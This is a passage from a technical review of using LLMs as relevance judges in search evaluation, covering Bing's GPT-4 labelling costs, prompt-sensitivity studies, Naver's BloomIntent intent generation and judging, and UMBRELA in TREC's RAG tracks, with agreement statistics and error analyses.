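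These gold labels come from the person who ran the search, so nobody has to guess what the query meant. However, each search contributes only that person's intent. If everyone who typed "Hawaii honeymoon" in the gold data wanted hotels, the data can't show whether the LLM would recognise a good page of reviews by couples.

The switch let Bing's engineers measure more results and detect smaller differences. They also retrained parts of the ranking system on the new labels, changing nothing else, and got about six months' worth of normal improvement in one step.

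### What the labels cost

Thomas and colleagues compare four kinds of labeller, with typical crowd workers as the baseline.

| Labeller | Relative accuracy | Time to get labels | Relative throughput | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft employees | +24% | Hours to days | 1/100 | 8 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | Hours to days | 1/15 | 5 |
| Typical crowd workers | Baseline | Hours | 1 | 1 |
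| GPT-4 | +28% | Minutes to hours | 10 | 1/20 |

GPT-4 cost 1/100 as much as the best crowd workers and 1/160 as much as employees. It produced labels 150 times as fast as the best crowd workers and 1,000 times as fast as employees. It was only slightly more accurate, by about 8% over the best crowd workers (1.28/1.19) and 3% over employees (1.28/1.24).

At these ratios, the 240,000 labels in this report's hypothetical intent-level evaluation would cost the same as 12,000 typical crowd labels. Grading one results page against 65 intents, the average in Choi and colleagues' case study, would cost about as much as three crowd labels. A team could also spend the savings on more labels. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so 20 times as many would make it about 4.5 times smaller. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025)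 reports a larger gain. Cheap labels let the Pinterest team sample many more queries and divide them into groups of similar ones, which reduced the smallest change it could detect by about a factor of ten.

The table has no absolute prices, and its ratios depend on Microsoft's own contracts, staff and training. They also date from the GPT-4 period; the section on ExecJudges gives current prices. GPT-4's accuracy figure comes from the best prompt Microsoft found in private experiments, so an average prompt would have done worse. The table also omits the baseline accuracy of typical crowd workers. If +28% means 1.28 times that accuracy, they were right at most 78% of the time.

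The largest omission is the human work that makes the LLM's labels trustworthy, namely the gold labels, the weekly checks and the search for a good prompt. Suppose a team has people relabel one in 100 LLM labels and pays them the best crowd workers' rate, which is five times the typical rate. This adds 5/100 = 1/20 of the cost of a typical crowd label to each LLM label. That doubles the LLM's cost, making it 10 times cheaper than typical crowd workers instead of 20.

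Gold labels are a fixed cost. If employees supply 2,000 of them at 8 units each, the team spends 16,000 units, the price of 320,000 LLM labels. Bing can spread that cost over a huge number of labels, but a team that needs only 10,000 labels would spend less by hiring crowd workers for 10,000 units. The cost also recurs, because better models score almost perfectly on an old gold set. Microsoft has had to build harder sets to tell good prompts from very good ones.

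### The experiment on TREC-Robust

Bing's data is private, so Thomas and colleagues also tested the method on a public collection, from TREC's 2004 Robust Track. The assessors who labelled its documents had also written its topics, so Thomas and colleagues treated their labels as the gold standard. They drew 1,000 documents at each of three grades and had an in-house version of GPT-4 grade all 3,000. They merged the grades "relevant" and "highly relevant" for scoring.

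The prompt had five optional parts, which can be on or off in 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

| Optional part | What it adds to the prompt | Average change in κ |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Tells the model that it rates search quality | −0.04 |
| Description | Restates what the searcher is looking for | +0.01 |
| Narrative | Explains which documents count as relevant | +0.06 |
| Aspects | Asks for scores on topic and trustworthiness before the overall grade | +0.21 |
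| Multiple judges | Asks the model to imitate five raters in one answer | −0.13 |

κ against the TREC assessors ranged from 0.20, for the prompt with only the role and the imitated raters, to 0.64, for the prompt with the description, narrative and aspects. In an earlier study, crowd workers who relabelled 120 documents from the same collection had reached 0.24 to 0.52.

*Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (Keller, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) tested the best prompt on the same 3,000 documents with eleven models that anyone can download. Nine matched or beat GPT-4's 0.64, and the best reached 0.80. But the TREC labels have been public for two decades, so some of these models may have seen them in training. Thomas and colleagues had checked that GPT-4 could not reproduce the labels from memory.

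The κ of 0.64 also depends on the mix of documents. Two thirds of the sample was relevant, compared with 5.6% of the labelled documents in the full collection. When GPT-4 called a document in the sample relevant, the assessor agreed 94% of the time. The published figures imply that GPT-4 recognised about 79% of the relevant documents and wrongly accepted about 10% of the others. Among 1,000 documents in the original mix, it would find about 44 of the 56 relevant ones and also accept about 95 non-relevant ones. Only about a third of its "relevant" labels would then be right, and κ would be about 0.4. This is a rough estimate, because the sample also over-represented highly relevant documents, which are probably easier to recognise. Most documents are non-relevant to any one intent, so a team that tests a judge on a balanced sample will overestimate how often its positive intent labels are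 correct.

### Sensitivity to wording

Thomas and colleagues next took the best of the 32 prompts and paraphrased it 42 times without changing its structure. κ ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. One of the better versions replaced the formal definitions of the grades with "no match", "some match" and "great match", and raised κ from 0.64 to 0.72. It was not possible to tell from the wording which paraphrases would do well.

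A team with gold labels can pick the best prompt paraphrase. To test whether that is safe, the researchers split the 3,000 documents in half at random 1,000 times, chose the best paraphrase on one half and tested it on the other. The chosen paraphrase beat the original prompt in 989 of the 1,000 splits. Because they split by document rather than by topic, most topics probably had documents in both halves. The test is therefore stronger evidence for using the chosen prompt on new documents than on new topics.

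Rahmani and colleagues compared 42 sets of LLM labels from eight teams in the LLMJudge challenge, held at a 2024 workshop. The organisers' own entries show the effect of the prompt most clearly because they used three prompts on each of three models. The table gives their κ on four grades.

| Model | Simple request for a grade | Reasoning before the grade | Prompt from Thomas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
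| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-16k | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4-32k | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The choice of prompt changed κ by about 0.05 on the weakest model and 0.02 on the strongest, and the choice of model mattered more. The seven entries that used the newer GPT-4o all had κ values between 0.24 and 0.29, although five of them came from different approaches to prompting. NIST submitted three runs of one method to test reproducibility, and their κ values differed by less than 0.001.

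In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) asked 15 people who had published research on search and 15 LLMs to write judging prompts from the same guidelines. They tried the 72 usable prompts on three models. On yes/no labels, GPT-4o's average κ was 0.43 with prompts written by LLMs and 0.27 with prompts written by the researchers. Results from the researchers' prompts also varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 0.31, compared with 0.05 for the LLMs' prompts.

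Arabzadeh and Clarke conclude that grades are more sensitive to prompt wording than yes/no labels, but their figures are less clear. With the researchers' prompts, κ varied more on yes/no labels than on grades for all three models. However, the two smaller models' grades agreed with people barely better than chance, which leaves little room for κ to vary.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) give better evidence in *JudgeSense* that the type of question matters. They measured how often 25 recent LLM judges gave the same verdict under two wordings of an instruction, and subtracted the disagreement that appeared when they repeated one wording. Rewording reduced agreement by about 3 percentage points when the judge chose the more relevant of two passages, and by about 18 points when it rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. The relevance pairs were easy, since human assessors had graded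 one passage fully relevant and rejected the other. Borderline passages would probably have produced more changes. A judge that is consistently wrong can also score perfectly on this measure.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects of prompt wording in other kinds of judging, such as rating dialogue and checking answers to questions. The study gave five models five wordings of each instruction. When a model judged the same items five times with one wording, Fleiss' κ between the rounds was 0.89. Agreement averaged 0.40 across the five wordings, while human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. No wording was reliably the best.

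They recommend combining verdicts from several prompt wordings. Using five wordings for every item would raise the LLM's cost in Bing's table from 1/20 to 1/4 of a typical crowd label. Their cheaper method, which uses extra wordings selectively, kept 86% of the gain in stability for about twice the cost of a single prompt, or 1/10 of a crowd label. Using separate prompts is different from asking a model to imitate five raters in one answer, which lowered κ in the TREC-Robust experiment.

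### Good at ranking systems, poor at finding hard queries

Search teams use labels mainly to choose the best system and to find queries that need work. Thomas and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels for both uses. They had GPT-4 relabel the documents that TREC had judged and that the track's 110 runs had returned in their top 100. They then ranked the runs and the queries by the human labels and by GPT-4's labels, using three scores.

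| Score | τ for the order of runs | τ for the order of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents in the top 10 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Rank-biased precision, which favours the top ranks | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Mean average precision | 0.77 | 0.42 |

The two sets of labels ordered roughly 7% to 12% of run pairs and about 28% of query pairs differently. The same three runs ranked highest under all three scores, although no τ for runs reached the 0.9 minimum that Arabzadeh and Clarke suggest.

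Much of the gap comes from averaging. With the top-10 score, a run's result depends on about 2,500 labels (250 queries × 10 documents), so many of the LLM's errors cancel out, whereas a query's result depends on only ten. Many queries also have similar scores, so a single wrong label can change their order. Human and LLM labels agreed better on the queries at the extremes, and the worst query was the same under both for two of the three scores.

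An intent label is more vulnerable to judging errors than a query score, because a team that grades whole pages has only one label for each intent on each page. Suppose a system serves 80 of 100 intents and fails 20, and an LLM judge makes errors at the rates estimated above for TREC-Robust. The judge correctly flags 18 of the 20 failures but also flags 17 of the 80 successes. As a result, 17 of the 35 flagged intents are not failures, and the system appears to serve 65% of intents instead of 80%.

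The same labels can still show which of two systems serves more intents if the judge's error rates are the same for both. To find the failing intents, a person has to check the list. In this example, the person would read 35 cases instead of 100 and miss two of the 20 failures.

### Does writing out the need help?

Intent-level judges work from a written need, which gives them more information than the query alone. TREC topics, for example, include a description and a narrative as well as the query. For the query "hubble telescope achievements", the description specifies achievements since the telescope's launch in 1991, and the narrative rules out documents that discuss only its shortcomings and repairs.

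The description added just 0.01 to κ and the narrative 0.06. Thomas and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may already have had enough information about these topics for the text to add little. They still expect less accurate labels for queries that come from a live search engine with no description of what the searcher needs.

Keller and colleagues had LLMs write the missing descriptions and narratives, then gave these to four LLM judges. Two of their collections, from TREC's 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning Tracks, contain real Bing queries but don't state what the searchers needed.

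The four judges called 71% of the 2019 passages relevant when given only the query and 60% when given a full written topic, compared with 44% for the human assessors. For 2020 the shares were 63%, 51% and 32%. The judges also agreed with each other more when given the full topic, with Fleiss' κ rising from 0.39 to 0.43 for 2019 and from 0.43 to 0.49 for 2020.

The labels also became a little more reusable. The researchers removed the passages that only one team had retrieved and checked whether the ranking of systems changed. For a score that counts results far down the list, the correlation between the rankings before and after the removal rose from 0.76 to 0.78 for 2019 and from 0.88 to 0.91 for 2020.

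Agreement with human grades depended on what information the LLM had when it wrote the topic. The table gives this agreement as κ for one of the judges, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b.

| Collection | Query only | Topic written from the query | Topic written from the query and example documents (best result) | Topic written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Learning 2019 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.46 | None exists |
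| Deep Learning 2020 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.46 | None exists |
| Robust 2004 | Not reported | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

An LLM that saw only the query could write a plausible topic, but adding that topic didn't make the judge agree more with people. Generated topics helped when the LLM also saw at least one relevant and one non-relevant document, which requires some existing labels. On Robust 2004, the original topics written by people were clearly better than the generated ones.

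These results favour intent-level judging in one respect, because a written need makes LLM judges less generous and more consistent with one another. But they can agree on the wrong label, so their consistency isn't evidence of accuracy.

Topics written from the query alone did poorly, but this is less of a problem for generated intents. Keller and colleagues' judges had to match assessors who had their own idea of what the searcher wanted, and a generated topic could easily describe a different need. In intent-level evaluation, people and the LLM can both read the same generated intent, so a wrong guess about the searcher doesn't by itself make their labels differ. However, both may then be grading the page against something few searchers want.

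## BloomIntent at Naver: generated intents judged by an LLM

Bing's LLM grades results against the query a user typed. In BloomIntent, LLMs first write the intents and then grade the results page against each one. Researchers at KAIST and Seoul National University in South Korea built it with Naver, one of the country's two most popular search engines, and Naver funded the work.

A method like this needs people to check whether the generated intents are things a searcher might want, and whether the judge's verdicts on those intents are right. Choi and colleagues checked both, and for the verdicts they published enough counts to show where the judge goes wrong and in which direction.

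### From a short query to dozens of intents

To prepare, Choi and colleagues sampled 100 search sessions from a week of logs in November 2024 for each of three query categories (shopping, local and knowledge). They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o three times which differences between searchers would lead them to expect different answers to the same query, then merged its responses by hand. This produced six or seven attributes per category. One shopping attribute is price sensitivity, with values such as "discount seeker" and "luxury buyer". All the sessions came from people who had typed more than 100 queries that week, so the attributes may fit occasional users less well.

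For each new query, the pipeline then runs five steps.

1. It fetches the top results from Google and Naver, and GPT-4o condenses them into a background note of at most 200 words.
2. GPT-4o combines attribute values into up to ten believable searcher profiles, for example a beginner in no hurry who is comparing prices.
3. GPT-4o writes 100 expanded queries, each adding no more than two words to the original. Half of them follow the profiles and half ignore them. For the clothing brand "Patagonia", an expanded query might be "Patagonia Synchilla reviews". Another prompt removes duplicates.
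4. GPT-4o matches each expanded query to between one and three of 11 intent types, such as finding a specific fact or picking the best item from several. The types come from a 2016 taxonomy of 20. Choi and colleagues dropped nine of them, including the wish to reach a particular website.
5. A second OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes each intent as one sentence of at most 15 words, such as "Check promotions for Hawaii honeymoons". A final prompt filters out vague, repeated or implausible intents.

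The number of intents kept per query ranged from 29 to 125 across the 60 queries in the case study.

### What the judge reads

GPT-4o next grades the results page of the original query against every intent. It labels satisfaction yes or no, grades relevance, clarity and reliability from 0 to 2, and briefly explains each judgment. Each criterion has its own prompt, so a query with 65 intents needs 260 calls, which at Bing's prices would cost about as much as 13 crowd labels. Choi and colleagues don't report their costs.

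The judge reads only the title and preview text of each result, not the linked page, and it skips results that consist only of an image or a video. If the best answer for a honeymooning couple is a video, the results page gets no credit for it. A promising preview earns credit even if the linked page is disappointing. For clarity, the judge sees only the top two sections of the results page.

Finally, the system groups intents with similar meanings into clusters, about ten per query. An interactive chart shows each cluster as a circle, positioned by average satisfaction and sized by the number of intents in it. The size reflects how many intents the LLM wrote, not how many people have them.

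### Are these things people want?

To test the intents, Choi and colleagues took 180 queries from a year of a Korean search engine's logs, 60 from each category. All were frequent queries of one to three words. The researchers chose some queries that led people to many different pages and some that led most people to the same few, and they included both queries that people often had to refine and queries that they rarely did.

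The first test compared the expanded queries with what people had typed next. The pipeline produced 9,873 expanded queries for the 180 originals, and the logs contained 7,427 real follow-ups. The researchers matched each expanded query to its closest real follow-up using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. The average score was 0.83 out of 1, which is hard to interpret because generated and real follow-ups both tend to repeat the original query. For example, "Beams limited edition" and "Beams Japan" scored 0.742 although they share only a brand name.

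The human check is more informative. Five outside annotators judged the 491 expanded queries least like any real follow-up, the bottom 5%. By majority vote, 84% were relevant to the original query and 86% described a plausible search. Fifty of the plausible ones were also novel, such as "Sapporo ryokan seasonal discount". Since most of even these queries were relevant and plausible, few of the others are likely to be nonsense.

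However, Choi and colleagues checked only whether each generated query resembled something people had typed, not whether everything people had typed had a generated counterpart. If the pipeline missed a common need, the scores would not change. The TREC subtopics also missed intents, and BloomIntent's longer lists probably help, but Choi and colleagues did not measure by how much.

The second test evaluated the finished intents. For 33 queries, three people rated 20 intents from BloomIntent and 20 from a baseline that generated intents with o3-mini, using one short prompt adapted from a published query-expansion method.

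| Average per query, out of 20 intents | BloomIntent | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Specific enough to judge | 19.45 | 16.03 |
| Realistic | 18.91 | 12.85 |
| Realistic and novel | 1.91 | 2.06 |

BloomIntent's intents were more realistic than the baseline's in all three categories. It scored lowest on local queries, at 17.27 out of 20, and only ten of the 20 intents passed for one of those queries. It averaged more novel intents than the baseline on shopping queries (5 per query against 1.55) but fewer on knowledge queries (0.36 against 4.09).

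The baseline was weak. It had no search results, searcher profiles or filtering step, so the test can't show which of these made the difference. The raters also saw the background note that BloomIntent had used to write its intents, which may have made those intents look more natural.

A bigger limitation is that "realistic" means only that some searcher might have the intent, not how many do. Evaluation on synthetic needs can also mislead when they differ from real ones, as *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) describes in a working system that retrieves documents for an LLM to answer from. Adding an LLM to the search step raised coverage over plain search by 33 percentage points on one set of synthetic queries, but by 14 points on real queries from the same system. The synthetic queries were longer and used broader vocabulary, which made plain search look worse than it was.

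BloomIntent's use of real logs and its two-word limit protect it from some of this, but the judge still grades against sentences that an LLM wrote. *Using Large Language Models to Generate, Validate, and Apply User Intent Taxonomies* recommends that human experts check LLM-written intents, partly because a feedback loop can form when an LLM also applies them.

### Agreement with three experts

To test the LLM judge, Choi and colleagues took the most central intent from each of up to ten clusters per query, which gave 1,664 query-intent pairs across 180 queries. Three trained evaluators who worked with Naver first marked any intent that made no sense, then graded the results page on the same four criteria as the model. The satisfaction results cover 1,614 pairs, so the evaluators probably rejected about 50 intents, or 3%.

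Three experts graded on four criteria, giving roughly 19,000 human grades in total. The table compares the model with the experts' majority label. The last two columns separate the pairs on which all three experts agreed from those on which they disagreed.

| Criterion | Agreement | κ | Agreement where experts were unanimous | Agreement where experts split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (2 grades) | 72.1% | 0.445 | 79% | 56% |
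| Relevance (3 grades) | 57.2% | 0.348 | 71% | 40% |
| Reliability (3 grades) | 61.2% | 0.381 | 68% | 51% |
| Clarity (3 grades) | 55.4% | 0.310 | 65% | 43% |

Choi and colleagues call this agreement "moderate" in one place and "fair" in another. *LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as "substantial agreement".

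Much of the disagreement between the model and the experts on relevance and clarity comes from the middle grade. The experts graded 454 pages partly relevant to the intent, and the model agreed on 125 of them (27.5%), which is worse than picking one of the three grades at random. The model graded 189 of the rest irrelevant and 140 fully relevant. On clarity, it matched 29.1% of the experts' middle grades.

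On reliability, though, it matched 62% of them. The reliability prompt defines the middle grade by the type of source, such as a blog or a wiki, while the relevance prompt defines it as related to the intent but not fully satisfying it. A model can identify a blog more easily than it can judge whether a result fully satisfies an intent. The middle grade was also the most common reliability grade, which makes it easier to match.

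A team can avoid part of the problem by making relevance a yes-or-no label. Based on the published counts, merging "partly relevant" with "fully relevant" gives 77% agreement and a κ of about 0.47, while merging "partly relevant" with "irrelevant" gives 72% and about 0.44. Either way, the results for relevance are about as good as those for satisfaction.

### The satisfaction counts

Satisfaction is the main score in BloomIntent, and the appendix to the paper gives its full table of counts.

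| | Model: satisfied | Model: unsatisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: satisfied | 623 | 144 | 767 |
| Experts: unsatisfied | 307 | 540 | 847 |
| Total | 930 | 684 | 1,614 |

Choi and colleagues report from this table that the model agreed with the experts on 63.8% of the pairs they judged unsatisfied and 81.2% of those they judged satisfied. The remaining figures are derived from the same counts. The experts judged 48% of the pairs satisfied and the model 58%. The experts agreed with 79% of the model's unsatisfied judgments but only 67% of its satisfied ones.

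The size of the ten-point gap depends on how good the search engine is. In Lee, Zeng and colleagues' *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, an imperfect judge overestimates a low success rate and underestimates a high one. With BloomIntent's error rates, the share of intents that the model would call satisfied is:

model's share = 0.81 × true share + 0.36 × (1 − true share)

| True share of satisfied intents | Share the model would report |
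|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 20% | 45% |
| 48% | 58% |
| 66% | 66% |
| 90% | 77% |
| 100% | 81% |

These estimates assume that the model makes errors at the same rate everywhere. They imply that the model would still judge about a third of the intents satisfied in a cluster where every intent fails, and that a 20-point improvement would show up as nine points. A team can correct such averages with a few human labels, as Amazon's PRECISE method does.

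### An ambiguous task or a lenient judge?

Choi and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the task itself. Their experts split two to one on 31% of the satisfaction labels, a smaller share than on the other criteria. The model's κ was 0.10 on those pairs and 0.58 on the unanimous ones. When trained people disagree about a case, a model's failure to match their majority is only weak evidence that it judged badly.

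The published counts also allow the model to be compared with a single expert, which is fairer. When all three experts gave the same label, any two of them agree. When they split two to one, only one of the three possible pairings agrees. Two randomly chosen experts therefore agree on 69% + 31%/3 = 79% of satisfaction labels. By the same method, the model agrees with a randomly chosen expert on 71%. The corresponding κ values are roughly 0.58 between experts and 0.42 between the model and an expert.

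About 29% of the model's labels differ from an expert's, whereas 21% of a second expert's labels would. Ambiguity accounts for most of the disagreement, as Choi and colleagues argue, but the model is still clearly a worse labeller than another expert would be. It also made 234 of its 452 satisfaction errors on pairs where all three experts agreed, and task ambiguity is a poor explanation for those errors.

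The direction of the errors suggests a second cause. Ambiguous cases should make a judge's labels too high about as often as too low, but the model's satisfaction labels were too high 307 times and too low 144 times. That looks like leniency, the tendency of LLM judges to be more generous than people. The results for the other three criteria complicate this explanation.

| Criterion | Model graded higher than experts | Model graded lower than experts |
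|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 307 | 144 |
| Relevance | 210 | 469 |
| Reliability | 341 | 280 |
| Clarity | 260 | 456 |

The same model graded the same pages more generously than the experts on satisfaction and more strictly on relevance and clarity. The experts marked similar shares of the pairs as satisfying (48%) and fully relevant (47%), while the model marked 58% as satisfying and only 40% as fully relevant.

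The wording of the prompts probably explains this. Under the satisfaction prompt, the model should accept results that don't answer the question directly if they are clearly related and useful, and the page only has to "reasonably" meet the need. The relevance prompt is stricter. Under it, mentioning the right topic is never enough, and a list of products doesn't count as relevant for someone who wants a comparison.

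The paper defines clarity as how well the page organises and conveys its content, but the model was prompted to judge whether the top two sections satisfy the intent. If the experts followed the paper's definition, they and the model were grading different things.

A judge's leniency can therefore depend on the instructions as well as the model. *Improving Item Discoverability in e-Commerce Search via Related Intent Generation* (2026) reports that an LLM judge was stricter than people in a similar setting. The LLM graded generated shopping suggestions, and three experts labelled 50 of them as a check. For the query "kids lunch", the experts counted grape tomatoes as a novel idea, but the LLM did not.

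This is fairly good news for a team that wants to use the method, because a prompt is easy to change. The team could tighten the satisfaction prompt and test it against the same expert labels, paying particular attention to intents about reviews. Three lines of the prompt tell the model to accept ratings, personal stories and scattered experiences for such intents. In the "Hawaii honeymoon" example, the page failed to meet the need for reviews by couples, and a judge with these instructions might well miss that. Choi and colleagues don't break the errors down by type of intent.

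After any such change, the 72% no longer applies. *Dear Algo* (2026) argues that a validation result applies only to the set-up that was tested, including the model version, prompt, grading scale and threshold. BloomIntent's figures are for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o judging Korean results pages for short, popular queries.

A newer model would not necessarily solve the problem. In *SEEK*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several on whole results pages from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. People had labelled each page good, fair or bad for the query as a whole, with no separate intents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol told good pages from the rest with 74.5% accuracy, but the middle grade, "fair", was still the hardest for it. The two datasets differ, so this doesn't measure progress since GPT-4o.

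Huang and colleagues gained more from training on local labels. They trained a small open model on about 169,000 human-labelled pages and gave it written criteria chosen to suit each page. On 24,000 pages from live traffic, it matched expert-checked labels 84.2% of the time, compared with 78.3% for outsourced human reviewers. It finished in under an hour, while the reviewers took 36.5 hours. A team without that many human labels can't expect the same result.

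### Using the labels for triage

The model flagged 684 of the 1,614 pairs, or 42%, and these included 64% of all the failures. Reviewing 42% of the pairs at random would find only about 42% of the failures, so the flags save work. For a typical query with 65 intents, the same rates would give about 28 flags, 22 of them correct. A team that read only the flagged intents would miss another 12 failures.

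The labels are therefore much better for finding some problems than for showing that there are none. A flagged intent usually points to a real failure, but a satisfied label is only weak evidence that the search results met the intent.

As in the Bing example, the flags would be less reliable on a better search engine. If 80% of intents were satisfied and the model made errors at the same rates, fewer than half of its flags would be right.

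Clusters contain six or seven intents on average, so random errors partly cancel out. But even if errors were independent, about one in five clusters of seven failing intents would appear mostly satisfied. The true figure is probably higher, because the intents in a cluster are similar and the model judges them against the same page, which makes it likely to repeat its mistakes.

Choi and colleagues tested the judge on only one search engine's pages, so their results can't show whether it would correctly pick the better of two engines. They also didn't test whether fixing a flagged intent made real searchers happier.

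### What four specialists would do with the scores

The case study gives some idea of how professionals would use labels of this quality. Four specialists from a commercial search company, with one to 16 years of experience, each spent about 90 minutes with BloomIntent. They explored the 60 prepared queries and then ran one of their own.

The specialists would use BloomIntent to find weak intents, decide which problems to investigate first and study a single query in depth. One tried "carry-on luggage liquid" and found low satisfaction for a cluster of intents about comparing different countries' rules. If such intents were common, the specialist said, the results page should link to a comparison. Another wanted to run 10,000 shopping queries and look for needs that often went unmet, such as comparing duty-free prices with online ones. A third saw BloomIntent as useful for quick first assessments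 of trending queries, before human evaluators get to them.

None of the specialists wanted BloomIntent to replace human evaluation. One said, "I don't trust it 100%," but would still use it to decide where to look more closely. The specialists valued the intents at least as much as the scores. They said that human evaluators tend to think of the same few needs, such as purchase links and reviews for any shopping query, and rarely explain what a poor page is missing. BloomIntent could help with this even if people did all the grading, because a team could give its evaluators the list of intents without the LLM's verdicts.

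They also doubted that they could review every cluster for every query by hand, and asked for summaries across many queries. The plan to run 10,000 queries would provide these, but nobody would check the individual judgments behind the totals. The totals would be misleading if the judge were more lenient on some kinds of need than on others, because the needs it passes too easily would not show up as problems.

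### How much each intent should count

The specialists mainly wanted help with priorities, and three of the four wanted to know which queries or intents deserved attention first. Improving a shared results page for one intent may push down results that serve another. BloomIntent's averages weight every intent equally, so a need counts for more if the LLM wrote many variants of it. Analysts can switch off intents or whole clusters in the interface, which helps with odd cases but doesn't supply weights.

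The specialists commonly suggested matching each intent to real follow-up queries and weighting it by their frequency. This is better than counting LLM-written variants, but it is biased because people mostly type a follow-up when the first page didn't give them what they wanted. An intent that the page serves well would get a low weight, even if it is the most common reason for the search. Such weights would suit a list of things to fix, but not an overall satisfaction score, because they would largely leave out satisfied searchers. Clicks on the original results page, which some earlier collections used as weights, also capture people who found what they wanted.

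Log-based weights also work against one purpose of BloomIntent, which is to reveal needs that the logs don't show. A novel intent has no follow-ups to count, so its weight would be zero. NTCIR's extra half vote was a simple way to keep such intents in the score.

Evidence that weights based on behaviour improve an evaluation comes from advertising. Zhang and colleagues work at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, and choose product adverts for people who haven't typed any query. They infer a person's intents from the products that the person viewed, put in a basket or bought over 30 days. Similar products with the same kind of event form one intent, and its weight is:

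weight = log(1 + number of events) × strength of the event

The strength is 3 for a purchase, 2 for adding to a basket and 1 for anything else. With natural logarithms, one purchase has a weight of 2.1 and five views of similar running shoes have a combined weight of 1.8. An LLM judges whether an advertised product is relevant to each intent. The product counts as relevant to the person if the weights of the matching intents add up to at least 7.

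Zhang and colleagues compared the resulting scores with the rate at which adverts led to purchases. The correlation was 0.29 with equal weights for all intents and 0.50 with the weights above. Judging a person's whole history, without grouping or weights, gave a correlation of 0.24 and needed about 30 times as many LLM calls.

The size of this gain is uncertain, because the confidence interval around 0.50 runs from 0.29 to 0.68 and its lower end equals the result for equal weights. The researchers also chose the threshold of 7 from the same 30 days of data. That threshold isn't equally strict for weighted and unweighted intents, which may explain part of the difference. Weighting is also harder in search, because Snap weights one person's intents by what that person did, while a search team has to estimate how common each intent is among everyone who types the query.

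## TREC 2024 and 2025: nuggets and sub-narratives judged by people and by models

Choi and colleagues tested their judge on one search engine's pages, but TREC has tested LLM judges on dozens of systems. In 2024 it started a Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) track for systems that retrieve documents and have an LLM write an answer from them. The requests have many parts. The organisers labelled each part separately and collected both human and LLM labels for the same runs.

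### UMBRELA, a public version of Bing's judge

Thomas and colleagues released no software for Bing's method. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the judge as *UMBRELA*, an open-source tool that uses OpenAI's public GPT-4o. The name stands for "UMbrela is the Bing RELevance Assessor".

The prompt contains a query, a passage and definitions of four grades, from 0 (nothing to do with the query) to 3 (dedicated to the query and containing the exact answer). As in Thomas and colleagues' best prompt, the model scores the passage on topic and trustworthiness before it chooses a grade. The prompt is public, so other researchers can try it on other models. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) tests it on open-source ones.

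Upadhyay and colleagues used UMBRELA, an LLM-based assessor, to relabel passages from TREC's Deep Learning Track for 2019 to 2023. Its agreement with the NIST assessors, measured by κ, was between 0.31 and 0.37 on four grades and between 0.42 and 0.50 on two. Thomas and colleagues had measured 0.64, but on a sample rich in relevant documents. UMBRELA matched about 75% of the assessors' lowest grades but only about 30% of their "highly relevant" ones. Its labels still ranked the runs in nearly the same order as the human labels, with τ between 0.87 and 0.94.

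Some of the disagreements look like human mistakes. For the query "what is the daily life of thai people", an assessor gave the top grade to a passage about the colours of the Thai flag, and GPT-4o gave it 0.

### Does a person in the loop help?

The 2024 RAG track was a stricter test, because the labels did not exist when OpenAI trained the model. The organisers took 301 queries from Bing's logs a few weeks before the deadline, such as "what is vicarious trauma and how can it be coped with?". In the part of the track that covers retrieval alone, 19 teams submitted 77 runs. The organisers pooled the top 20 passages of each run, and Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared four ways of labelling the pools:

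- **Manual:** NIST assessors graded every passage, for 27 queries.
- **Filtered:** UMBRELA removed the passages that it graded 0, and assessors graded the rest without seeing its grades, for 29 queries.
- **Edited:** UMBRELA removed the same kind of passages, and assessors saw its grades for the rest and could change them, for 30 queries.
- **Automatic:** UMBRELA graded everything, for all 301 queries.

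Filtering reduced the number of passages that assessors had to read by about 40%.

The next table compares UMBRELA's labels with each set of human labels on the same queries. The score is nDCG over the first 20 or 100 results, a measure that gives more credit to relevant passages near the top. The per-query figure is the average of the τ values for each query.

| Human labels | τ for runs, top 20 | τ per query, top 20 | τ for runs, top 100 | τ per query, top 100 |
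|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Filtered | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Edited | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The run rankings agree about equally well in all three rows. The per-query figures are higher where assessors saw UMBRELA's grades, but the assessors may have left many of those grades unchanged, so the higher figures don't mean that the assisted labels were better.

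The researchers also found that the assisted labels produced run rankings no closer to the manual ones than UMBRELA alone did. They concluded that human help brought no obvious benefit to justify its cost.

That conclusion applies only to ranking runs, and even there the test was weak. The manual, filtered and edited labels each cover a different set of about 30 queries. Rankings based on different queries would differ somewhat even if every label were perfect, and this noise could hide a modest benefit. The study also can't show whether the assisted labels were more accurate for single queries, where accuracy was lowest.

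Using fewer queries lowered the average τ for runs on the top 20, from 0.89 with all 27 manual queries to 0.77 with random thirds of them.

UMBRELA also gave higher grades than the assessors. The table shows the average number of passages per query at each grade for the 27 manual queries.

| Labeller | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
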